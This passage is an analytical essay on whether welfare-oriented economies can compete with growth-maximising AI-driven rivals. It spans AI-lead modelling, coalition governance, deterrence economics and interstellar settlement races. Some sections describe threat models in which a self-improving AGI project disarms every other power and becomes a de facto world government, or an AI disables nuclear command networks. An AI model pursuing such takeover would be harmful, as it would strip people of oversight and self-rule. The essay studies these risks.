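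The leader might progress too fast for rivals to keep up by copying. If its AI develops products a hundred times faster than people do, a rival that relies on human engineers may spend months copying a machine that is already obsolete. A rival with AI nearly as good could copy much faster. Davidson remains unsure, but thinks the most likely way for a bloc to succeed is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power could also impose the necessary secrecy, but it would be a poor guardian of anyone's welfare.

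Finally, a coalition that outgrows the rest sets a precedent for some of its own members to do the same to the others. If 100 people have equal wealth, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the members together, and that a single country's government could prevent a split. AI might also help members make binding promises, or people might join despite the risk.

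Welfare spending makes a coalition easier to split. If a coalition diverted a fifth of its investment to welfare, members who left and reinvested everything would need only 44% of its output to outgrow the rest. If it diverted a third, they would need 40%. The coalition could therefore defeat every outside rival and still lose to a growth economy formed by former members, unless it could stop members from leaving or taking their machines with them.

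### When an early lead lasts

A bloc might pull away through a head start in AI, whatever its size. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the RAND Corporation, models two blocs with gaps in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware that runs it. When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, two equations decide whether the lead lasts:

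yearly change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = *d* × technology gap + *e* × deployment gap

Deployment is how much of the economy's work AI does. *a* and *e* are usually negative, because followers copy and catch up. *b* and *d* are positive, because wider use provides experience that improves AI, and better AI is worth using more widely. If *a* and *e* are both negative, the lead fades when *a* × *e* is greater than *b* × *d* and grows when *a* × *e* is less.

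Suppose catching up would close a fifth of each gap every year, so that *a* and *e* are −0.2. If *b* and *d* are both 0.1, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, they eventually widen by about 10% a year, even though the follower copies just as fast as before.

A lead can last for two other reasons. If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, *a* becomes positive and the technology gap becomes self-reinforcing, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. When computers are scarce, the leader can also use its higher income to buy more of them, and the additional use improves its AI further.

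Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62%, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital could move. Sytsma calculates that two blocs that started equal would need a growth gap of about 26 percentage points to end up that far apart.

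These percentages are weak evidence of how likely such dominance is. Sytsma drew values of *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion, and those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without an explosion, only 82, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. The study therefore gives good reason to fear AI that rapidly improves itself, but weaker reason to expect extreme dominance from deployment and reinvestment alone.

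Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One option, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Another, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Hundredfold gaps prevented by the strongest version | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
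| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Weak measures taken early generally did better than strong measures taken late. A shorter account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. A welfare economy that was behind would have to act while the gap still looked manageable, when it might easily be wrong about the danger.

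The simulations don't cover welfare spending, because the saving rates in the model are fixed. But the equations suggest that a coalition whose lead depended on reinvesting income in computers would weaken that lead by spending the income on people. If its lead came from AI that improved itself, it could probably afford much more welfare spending, as long as it protected the research. A lead in AI is also worth little until somebody uses it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and could sometimes fail.

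### Who would control the coalition

A coalition could end up ruling the world without planning to. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the AI follows. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army of machines and disarm every other power. The project would become a world government by default, and its internal rules would become the world's constitution.

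Forethought therefore prefers a project run by several democratic governments to one run by a company or a single state. A company's chief executive might ignore or outwit the board, but in a coalition the other governments could resist if one turned authoritarian. Forethought advises against including every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

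Another argument is that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This may be a reasonable measure of how many different moral views would be represented in the project, but it is a weak measure of fairness because it makes excluding over 7 billion people seem minor.

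Abuse would be hard to correct. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton raises the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent. Dictatorships today face foreign enemies, lose people who flee and need soldiers who might refuse orders. A fully automated world government would have none of these weaknesses.

Even a well-meaning authority could stagnate. Carlsmith compares the danger to guilds and monopolies, which do worse work and keep out anyone who might do better. He also notes that people who call for more control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may well get a different one. People in a country with a bad policy can see neighbouring countries doing better, but a world government would have no neighbours for comparison, so it could repeat the same mistake for centuries. Bostrom thinks a singleton could avoid this by interfering little and allowing experiments,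 because it could always step in later. That assumes it would recognise beneficial developments, and harmful ones in time to act.

To keep early mistakes from becoming permanent, Forethought proposes making the first arrangement explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By then, advanced AI could help design a better one. But whoever held power when the term ended might prefer to keep it, and no outsider would be strong enough to make them renegotiate.

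The coalition's own values could also drift towards growth. Carlsmith suggests that agents who come to value useful things like power for their own sake gain a competitive advantage, so selection may favour such agents at every level of a society. Suppose two equal members of a coalition each earn a 30% annual return, and the first spends a tenth of that return on people while the second spends three tenths. After 20 years the first is more than three times as large as the second. If votes were proportional to output, its share of the vote would rise from 50% to 77%, and it would control the coalition's welfare policy.

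Forethought recommends fixed votes, though for a different reason. If votes were proportional to population, a member could seize control by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. Fixed votes would prevent both kinds of takeover, but they would become unfair as populations changed. If one member's population grew by 5% a year for 50 years and another's stayed the same, each person in the first would have a twelfth of the voting power of each person in the second.

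How much of this risk is worth accepting depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it would destroy everything of value. Even agents that only wanted to expand would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with intelligence, though nobody knows. He thinks we can count less on pleasure and kindness to the weak. A welfare economy exists to provide that kindness, so it has more reason than most to accept some central control.

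People outside the coalition would face the danger it was formed to escape. Forethought wants the coalition to give them large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. The benefits would be cheap, because once a 60% coalition had grown a hundredfold, 2% of its output would double everyone else's income. The assurances would be harder to make credible, because the coalition would by then be about fifty times the outsiders' size. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. Outsiders who doubted the coalition's promises would have the strongest reason to attack at the beginning, while they still had 40% of world output.

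## Poorer societies that survived beside stronger ones

A country can survive beside a much larger economy. North Korea has kept its government and territory, although South Korea's national income is about 56 times as large. The foragers of Stone Age Europe were probably better fed than the farmers they faced, yet foraging almost vanished from the continent.

### Farmers who lived worse and multiplied faster

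Early farmers seem to have worked longer for their food than foragers. Bowles (2011), in *The cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated the calories people got per hour from foraging and from growing cereals with hand tools. Foraging yielded about 50% more. A family that could feed itself with four hours of foraging would have needed six hours of farming.

Farmers were often less healthy too. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reviews research since the 1980s, which has found that people usually became shorter after taking up farming and their bones showed more disease, though in a few places height held steady or briefly rose. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods, risked famine, and lived in settlements where infections spread. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined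 407 adult skeletons from Central and South-East Europe and found that growth suffered when farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover.

Some of the lost height was genetic, however, because the farmers who followed Europe's foragers were genetically shorter. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* predicted people's heights from ancient DNA, and the predictions also fall sharply when farming arrives. Marciniak and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, allowed for this by comparing the bones of 167 ancient Europeans with their genes. Relative to earlier foragers, Neolithic farmers were still about 3.8 cm shorter than their genes predicted, though the result was only narrowly statistically significant. Bowles adds, in New Scientist (2011), that farmers may have been sickly because they lived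 close to each other and to their animals, so small skeletons alone don't prove that harvests were poor.

Researchers disagree about why people took up farming. Bowles credits its social, military and demographic advantages. In his later theory, reported in WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), property matters more, because a family can own a field and its stored grain more easily than a wild herd. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* describes a model in which farming can emerge even if it never yields more than foraging.

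Once farming existed, higher birth rates could spread it. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies and less time between births while their population grew. One explanation is that their energy went into having more children instead of growing taller.

Even a tiny difference in birth rates would have been enough to shrink foragers' share of the population greatly. If farmers multiplied 0.1 percentage points a year faster than foragers, the ratio of foragers to farmers would have halved about every 690 years and fallen below 1% of its starting value after 5,000. The difference lasted for millennia, and farmers also needed land that foragers were using.

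Farming spread into Europe largely because farmers migrated there. *Ancient genomics* reports that a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago was genetically closer to southern Europeans than to three foragers from the same country. But the foragers left descendants. Predicted height rose again during the Neolithic, probably because the two groups had children together. People in a welfare economy could likewise survive as a minority in their rival's society after their own society had disappeared.

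### What distance protected

Assadi's exception is the Andaman Islands, where people kept foraging because no farmers could sail to them. The sea protected them as well as an army would have, without using any of their resources.

Better ships ended that protection. Britain founded a penal settlement on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. On nearby North Sentinel Island, a small community still forages and attacks visitors with bows and arrows. These weapons couldn't keep out a modern state, so the Sentinelese now depend on India's decision to leave them alone. Indian law forbids outsiders to land, but India could reverse that decision.

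A welfare economy that relies on natural barriers runs the same risk. If a new technology lets rivals attack with few resources, the economy may lose its protection when it is already too small to build another kind.

### How long cheap defence can hold

The cost-exchange ratio, κ, is what a defender must spend to cancel one unit of an attacker's spending. A defensive advantage means that κ is well below 1. The ratio varies widely between weapons. Shooting down an attack drone worth perhaps $35,000 with a Patriot missile, which costs about $4 million, gives a κ above 100. Shooting it down with a small $3,500 interceptor drone gives a κ of 0.1.

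If both economies spend the same share of output on arms, the defender can hold out until its rival is 1/κ times its size. Two economies that start equal reach that point after ln(1/κ)/*g* years, where *g* is the difference between their annual growth rates.

| κ | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 15.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 years | 23 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 230 years | 77 years | 15 years |
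| 0.01 | 461 years | 154 years | 30 years |

Making defence ten times cheaper therefore buys as much time as starting out ten times larger.

The defender may not need to hold out for long. When a rival growing at 30% a year reaches the limit of Earth's sunlight, a welfare economy that consumed a tenth of its net output would still be 40% of its rival's size. It would have been safe until then if defence cost less than 40% as much as attack (κ < 0.4). If it had followed the welfare optimum with θ = 2, it would be only 0.9% of its rival's size, and defence would have to cost less than a hundredth as much as attack.

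A defender can also put a larger share of its output into arms than its rival does, as the Soviet Union did, but it will grow more slowly if the money comes out of investment. In the 15.5-point case with κ = 0.1, raising military spending from 5% to 10% of net output while the rival stays at 5% gains the defender less than three extra years. Waiting to build the extra weapons until they are needed would slow growth less, if factories could produce them in time.

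### North Korea's weapons and what they cost

North Korea's national income was 48.5 trillion won in 2025, or 1.8% of the South's, according to Bank of Korea estimates in The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). Assadi's figure of about a twentieth was therefore too high. The estimates are rough because the North has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s and the Bank of Korea values Northern output at Southern prices, as Jones explains in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*.

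The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%* (2026) reports that South Korea has set its 2027 defence budget at 72.6 trillion won. That is about 2.7% of South Korea's 2025 income, but one and a half times North Korea's entire annual income.

The North spends a far larger share of its income on its military. The CIA World Factbook, in a copy kept by PRIA Technologies, puts this share at 20–30% of output between 2010 and 2020. American State Department figures in Kazinform's *N. Korea ranks №1 in military spending as percentage of GDP* put it at 13.4–23.3% for 2007 to 2017, the highest in the world. A quarter of the North's 2025 income would be about 12 trillion won, a sixth of the South's military budget. The North could repel an invasion with that money alone only if κ were one sixth or less, and lower still if American forces joined in.

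North Korea threatens to make a war unbearable rather than trying to match the South. Seoul's northern districts are only 30 km from North Korean territory, within reach of its long-range artillery. Anderson and Press's *Lost Seoul?* (2025) estimates far fewer deaths from a bombardment than the hundreds of thousands that journalists and officials have often predicted. It starts with RAND's count of 864 long-range guns and rocket launchers and excludes those that are out of range or out of order, leaving about 324 for an attack on Seoul. Its model tracks how quickly allied fire destroys these weapons and how quickly people reach shelter.

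| How the attack starts | Estimated civilian deaths in Seoul |
|---|---|
| The North shells Seoul during a crisis (the likeliest case) | 2,600 |
| The North achieves surprise and fights unusually well | 4,600 |
| South Korea and the United States strike first | 700–1,100 |

RAND researchers estimated 6,620 to 10,680 deaths from an hour of shelling, with more if it continued. Anderson and Press argue that earlier studies gave too little weight to shelters and return fire. Their model leaves out injuries, damage to buildings and the effects on the world economy, so the war would be disastrous even if their lower figures are right.

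North Korea's artillery threat has weakened because the South could afford better weapons while the North's weapons aged. In a crisis, South Korea could save nearly 2,000 lives by attacking first, and Northern leaders who saw that they were losing their artillery might turn to nuclear weapons. A welfare economy whose conventional defences fell behind could become more dangerous to itself and its rival long before it became defenceless.

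North Korea's nuclear weapons are a more durable threat. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates that the country has about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 30 more, according to DW. South Korea's defence minister told parliament in August 2026 that the number was 80 to 120, but later attributed this figure to a private institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). *Countering the Risks of North Korean Nuclear Weapons* (Bennett, Choi and colleagues, 2021) warns that even a few could kill or seriously injure millions of people.

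Deterrence can outlast the 1/κ limit as long as enough of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike and reach their targets. A defender that tries to stop every attack has to spend more as its rival grows, but one that threatens retaliation only needs enough weapons to do terrible damage, however large the rival's economy becomes.

The case doesn't prove that weapons kept North Korea independent. By the mid-1990s many analysts thought its army was outmatched, and it didn't test a nuclear weapon until 2006, yet nobody invaded in the meantime. China's protection and South Korea's reluctance to start a war may have mattered as much.

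North Korea shows only that a far smaller economy can avoid conquest. It also provides poorly for its people, who have suffered for its survival. Jones reports that income per person is 28 times higher in the South and that people there live ten years longer. Rice in the North cost five times as much in May 2026 as two years earlier. Even frontline soldiers, who should get the best supplies, are reportedly malnourished.

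Threats that work on South Korea might not work on an automated growth economy. South Korean leaders want to protect the people of Seoul, but a rival that valued only growth would mostly care about losing machines. At 30% annual growth, it could rebuild after losing half its capital in a little over two years.

The growth-only economy would gain little by attacking. If it were 56 times larger, conquest would add at most 1.8% to its capital, or about three weeks of growth. Attacking would become more tempting near a growth ceiling, where the economy could grow only by gaining more land and sunlight, and rebuilding would be slow.

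### Will AI favour attack or defence?

κ can change even if nobody invents a new weapon. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more in the same kind of conflict. In their models of ground invasion and of cyberattack, extra investment first favours the attacker and later the defender. Two small armies on a long border leave gaps through which an attacker can pour its forces. If both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually guard the whole border.

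Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, with the same chance of finding each one, and the defender repairs whatever it finds in time.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
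| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. The last row shows that if a smaller economy finds 99% of its flaws, even a vastly larger attacker that finds all of them has only a 10% chance of getting in. But the welfare economy has to survive the dangerous middle period, repair its systems promptly, and check new software before using it.

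The same reasoning is less reassuring on land. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider what happens when both sides increase their investments, but a faster-growing attacker can increase its investment faster than the defender. If a welfare economy can fill its land border with machines, a rival may gain little by sending more attackers there, but a rival that can also attack by air, by sea or from orbit can always open another front.

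Nuclear deterrence fails if a rival can destroy or intercept the weapons. Assadi imagines that blocking nuclear missiles suddenly becomes easy. If only one nuclear power could do it, that power might conquer the world. If every country could, the advantage would pass to the one with the strongest conventional forces, probably the growth economy.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that advanced AI could help a state find hidden launchers and submarines, or build missile defences that work. They expect threatened states to sabotage a rival's AI projects before the rival gains these abilities. A welfare economy could try this while it is still strong enough, though sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent.

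In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence soon, because an attacker would need near-perfect confidence in its first strike and the other side could take countermeasures.

The arithmetic partly supports them. If a country has 60 warheads and the attacker has a 90% chance of stopping each one, about six get through on average, and the attacker escapes unharmed only 0.2% of the time. With a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, the attacker escapes 55% of the time, and with a 99.9% chance, 94%. If the country responded to the 99% system by building 600 warheads, the attacker's chance of escape would fall back to 0.2%.

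All these figures depend on the warheads succeeding or failing independently. An AI system that broke into the network carrying launch orders might disable all the warheads at once. A welfare economy would therefore be safer with several kinds of launcher and separate ways of commanding them.

### Purchases, persuasion and lost resources

No government would launch missiles because its own citizens had sold their land. A rival 56 times larger could spend 2% of its annual output on buying that land, which is more than the welfare economy produces in a year. The welfare economy could ban foreign buyers, but it would have to enforce the ban against landowners who could get very rich by selling and local companies that secretly worked for the rival.

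The rival might also win over officials and voters, or the AI systems that advise them. It could do some of this honestly, since a larger economy can offer good jobs or generous pensions to anyone who moves there. North Korea resists this kind of influence by sealing its border and punishing people who watch foreign films. A welfare economy that copied these methods would give up much of the human welfare it exists to protect.

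Weapons can't guarantee supplies either. In 2017 the United Nations imposed its toughest sanctions on North Korea because of its nuclear and missile programmes, and the country's output has only recently passed its 2017 level. Jones reports that China accounted for 98% of North Korea's official trade in 2024 and that trade between the two is still only about half its 2014 peak. Electricity is scarce, and consumption per person is less than 7% of South Korea's. A growth economy could do similar damage without sanctions by outbidding a smaller economy for fuel and minerals.

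A rival could also seize territory a little at a time. A threat to start a nuclear war over 1% of a country's land is hard to believe, because the war would harm the defender far more than losing the land. If the rival took 1% of what remained fifty times, the defender would keep 61%. To stop the first seizure, the defender would need conventional forces that could fight for every small piece of territory, and their cost would rise with the rival's spending.

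## Two civilizations settling space

Once automated economies use all the Sun's light, they can keep growing only by settling other stars. Nobody owns those stars, and nobody on Earth could protect a claim to one that a rival reached first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled such a race and found that competition at the frontier favours whoever devotes the most resources to reaching the next star.

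### Selection at the frontier

Colonists in the model send out seeds, machines that can land at a star, build industry and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that colonies act independently and differ in what they want. He also assumes that a star belongs to whoever lands a seed there first, and that the race has gone on long enough for anyone with a slower strategy to have fallen behind the front.

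Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to send, and how fast and how far they fly. Suppose it launches *N* seeds, of which one in *A* survives the flight. If *N* is larger than *A*, the lineage is multiplying, and it could trade some of that growth for speed by launching earlier with fewer seeds. Any lineage that did so would pull ahead. The frontier therefore moves at

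the largest value of *x*/*T* for which *N*/*A* ≥ 1

where *x* is the distance between stops and *T* is the time from one landing to the next. At that speed *N* equals *A*, so however many seeds a colony launches, on average only one of them founds another colony. The industry of a whole star system goes into replacing itself one stop further on.

Hanson leaves out spending on welfare, but it is easy to add. Suppose a colony needs 50 years of growth to build enough seeds, which then fly for another 50. A lineage that spends a tenth of its net output on welfare needs 55.6 years to build as many, so it advances about 5% more slowly. On Earth, an economy with that handicap would still own something after a century, but at the frontier, if both lineages set out from the same place, the faster one reaches every distant star first, leaving none for the slower one.

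Colonists who fall behind the front keep the preferences that put their ancestors at the front. They use up whatever supports fast growth and leave to chase the front, so hardly anyone stays to build something lasting. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. He admits that slower colonists with other preferences might follow and live on what remains. A welfare civilization could survive that way, but if it spread at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have reached only half as much space at any given time.

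### Postponing welfare until the frontier has passed

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman answered Hanson by imagining two civilizations competing to settle space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand like Locusts until the frontier had passed and produce welfare afterwards. His argument applies the strategy-stealing assumption to space. A patient economy on Earth might similarly wait to consume until it reached its growth ceiling.

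The Eudaimonians' only handicap is the weight of their extra instructions. A self-copying probe needs an AI, star maps and plans for industry, which might fill many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). An order to start producing welfare later might add a billionth to that. Engines, shielding and factories weigh far more than the data storage, so Shulman estimated that the order would slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, a Eudaimonian probe would be a hundredth of a light-year, or about four days, behind a Locust probe.

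Because space is expanding, distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to catch. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years, even for a probe travelling at the speed of light. Without this limit, the faster civilization would eventually surround the slower one, however small the handicap. The table shows the effects of different handicaps within the limit. It assumes that the two civilizations start at the same moment, ten light-years apart, and fly at constant speeds.

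| How much slower the Eudaimonians travel | Share of the reachable universe they settle first |
|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 49.9% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 44% |
| 1 part in a billion | 3% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 0.003% |

In a race without random delays, a civilization could give up Shulman's trillionth and lose almost nothing, but giving up a billionth would lose it nearly everything. Over 10 billion light-years, one part in a billion amounts to a delay of ten years. If dust, repairs and detours shifted arrivals by centuries, luck would decide most of the outcomes. If both economies set out from Earth, the slower one would depend entirely on such luck, because otherwise the faster one would arrive first everywhere.

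Postponement also requires the probes to keep their goals over many generations of copying. Computers can correct copying errors by comparing redundant copies and repairing the differences. If each copy of an instruction has a one-in-a-million chance of damage and a probe follows the majority of three copies, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion. This protects against copying mistakes, but it does less to stop an AI that learns on the way from reinterpreting what its makers asked for.

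The number of generations may matter as much as the error rate. Hanson's colonists hop between nearby stars, so small differences in speed can accumulate over thousands of stops. Sandberg and a colleague had earlier worked out how a civilization could send probes from one solar system directly to every reachable galaxy. That would take very few generations, so selection would have little time to act. Hanson and Sandberg's disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a probe can survive such a flight.

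Hanson largely accepted Shulman's argument in a comment. He agreed that a civilization that controlled much of the early frontier could end up with much of the unburned space if it first competed as hard as everyone else and used star systems only once they were too far behind the frontier to matter. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming a probe to be patient would be easier than finding a patient human.

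Hanson also pointed to his earlier work, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, which gives a less bleak picture of burnt-out systems. A lineage can stay at the front while leaving a few settlers behind, because selection opposes this only weakly. Those settlers can then repel later arrivals and repopulate the neighbourhood. Who ends up with a region depends on each lineage's share of the frontier multiplied by how often it leaves settlers. If Eudaimonians made up only 10% of the frontier but left settlers at every stop, while Locusts left them at one stop in a hundred, about 92% of the settled systems would start out Eudaimonian.

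He offers all this as a baseline, and puts the chance that his assumptions fit even 5% of our descendants at 5% or more.

### How much is worth burning for speed

Shulman's argument would be little comfort if the race itself used up most of what the Eudaimonians hoped to enjoy. Sandberg asks how much a fast expansion needs, assuming a civilization that can convert matter completely into energy. If it turns a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they fly at

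*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Burning half the mass gives 87% of light speed, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. The returns diminish quickly, although over 10 billion light-years the last of these steps still saves about 50 million years.

The total is still small, because one solar system contains so much mass. By Sandberg's figures, it could send at least 5,000 tonnes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. Going faster soon becomes hazardous, since at about 99.7% of light speed interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron, and dust grains would hit it with explosive force. Even a probe with 50 million times the mass-energy of one at 87% of light speed would require resources from a region only 464 times as wide. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion would take a very small part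 of the resources it can reach.

He allows for two exceptions. First, some routes may be so dangerous that nearly every probe fails, and a civilization that insists on taking them could use up any amount of material. Second, once all rivals have reached top speed, each can improve its odds only by sending more probes, which work like lottery tickets.

If chance decides who wins a contested target, the richer side will win more often. An economy that consumed a tenth of its net output would have 5% of its rival's resources by the time the rival used all the Sun's light, and might win about one contested target in twenty. It could do even worse if probes travel below top speed, because the richer side can then send a faster probe to every target.

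A poorer group can beat a careless richer one to a distant star. In Sandberg's example, the rich group holds 80% of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a star 200 light-years away, where they arrive after 240 years. The poorer group's probes would take 361 years if sent straight there. But if the group first spends between 7 and 40 years gathering material from nearby stars, it can arrive before the rich group, after as little as 214 years. The rich group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

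Sandberg doesn't think that these results make unregulated settlement safe. Rivals that lose contact can no longer enforce rules on each other, so they need to reach an agreement before anyone leaves. Bad rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste. A unit of energy will support far more computation in the cold universe of the distant future, and he estimates that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. Hanson adds that the home economy can send later, better ships to overtake colonists who break the rules, but only while it is still growing fast.

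### People who cannot wait

Instructions to provide welfare later add almost no burden to a probe because it carries no people to support, but the people at home need support throughout the race. At the 30% return used in the growth model, a welfare economy that gives its people 6% of its initial capital every year ends up a fifth smaller than its rival, or about nine months behind. One that consumes a tenth of its net output reaches the limit of the Sun's output eleven years after its rival.

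If both economies launch at that point, from the same solar system and at the same top speed, either delay means the welfare economy arrives second everywhere. With faster probes, it could still reach distant stars first. By Sandberg's arithmetic, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion makes up a year's delay over a billion light-years. Over 100 light-years, it would have to be 1% faster, so the late starter loses the nearby stars, which it needs to build faster probes.

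The burden of welfare spending falls mostly on the first decades. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as the world now uses. Once a civilization controls all of it, supplying today's population with a hundred times its present energy would take about five parts in a trillion, a share nearly as small as Shulman's estimate for the instructions. The share stays this small only if population and consumption both level off instead of growing with the economy.

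A newly settled star system can turn to welfare before the race ends elsewhere, once it has launched its own seeds and nothing more it builds could catch up with the frontier of settlement. So the sacrifice falls mainly on people alive before the first launches, and nearly all the people who benefit don't exist yet.

Anyone who wanted to travel with the frontier would slow it far more. Sandberg lists payloads from earlier proposals, including one of 30 grams and one of 500 tonnes. Launching the heavier one at the same speed takes about 17 million times as much matter and energy. A civilization that insisted on sending living passengers therefore could not match a rival that sent only machines.

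### A rival that wants to burn

Carlsmith doubts that patience and careful copying are enough. He imagines an expander that reaches a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to get to the next one 1% sooner. Civilizations that wanted happy people or paperclips would hate to do this, because they want to use the galaxy. They could agree with each other to expand more slowly, but the expander would gain nothing from such a deal or from a treaty on growth.

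If the two civilizations started ten light-years apart, a 1% speed advantage would confine the slower one to a region about 500 light-years in radius, a small patch of the Milky Way. The Eudaimonians would have to burn nearly everything they reached or give up almost all of the universe. Sandberg's limits are the best answer, since burning the rest of a galaxy gains nothing once dust and radiation stop probes from going faster. Carlsmith says the outcome depends on the physics of settlement, in which he is not an expert.

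Decent civilizations may face disadvantages besides their moral scruples and the frail bodies they must protect. The most effective strategy might involve exploitation, suffering or tyranny, which decent civilizations would count as losses even if the strategy won. Carlsmith observes that liberal societies have competed well for about a century, which is a short test given how many political systems might exist. People may also be easier to persuade of some bad values than of good ones.

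Caution could be especially damaging in a race for unclaimed stars. Suppose two civilizations ten light-years apart can both travel at almost the speed of light, and one spends a year deciding what it wants before it launches. That delay cuts its share of what they settle from 50% to 45%, and a ten-year delay would leave it with nothing. A civilization that never checks whether its plan is a mistake loses nothing to this kind of delay, even if the plan turns out to be bad by its own standards.

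Carlsmith concedes that he made the problem harder by choosing the opponent. Strategy stealing is fully safe only if it works against every possible set of values, but the particular rival that beats it may never arise in real competition. A cruel civilization might have its own scruples, or frail citizens to protect.

### Attack and defence between stars

If an expander could also take systems that others had settled, arriving first would not protect anyone. Eudaimonians would be forced into an arms race and put what they had saved into weapons. Several writers think distance prevents this. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) makes the most detailed case, but warns that he is not a physicist and could be wrong on specific points.

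He imagines a war between two civilizations, one using all the energy of the Milky Way and the other all the energy of the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Lasers around Andromeda's stars could together focus 10³⁵ watts on one target without warning, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attackers see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but it will miss a habitat that changes course at random.

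Projectiles at nine tenths of light speed can steer towards a moving target as they approach. But the light from their launch arrives first, which could give the defenders a quarter of a million years to prepare. Defenders can blind a projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course instead of destroying it, which takes far less energy than the attackers spent on launching it. Invasion ships are an even worse option for attackers because they have to brake, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

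Hanson and Sandberg also expect settled systems to be hard to take. Hanson thinks travel would use too many resources for conquest to be worthwhile, though he allows that destroying a system from a distance might take few. Sandberg assumes settlers who were losing could burn their own resources and leave the invaders with nothing. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's argument in 2026, concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. If so, a slower civilization would get a smaller share but keep what it had already settled.

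The argument is weakest for two economies that start in one solar system. A target that changes its speed by only one metre per second drifts further from its predicted position the older the attacker's information is:

| Distance from attacker to target | Age of the information when a laser beam arrives | Distance the target has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 light-minutes (roughly Earth to Jupiter) | 80 minutes | 5 km |
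| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 8.4 years | 265,000 km |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 160 billion km |

A beam a few hundred kilometres wide would easily cover the first distance but would hit at the second only by luck. Distance therefore protects a civilization only after it has spread out. Millidge himself excludes attackers who want destruction for its own sake and young civilizations, which he thinks a surprise attack could destroy with few resources.

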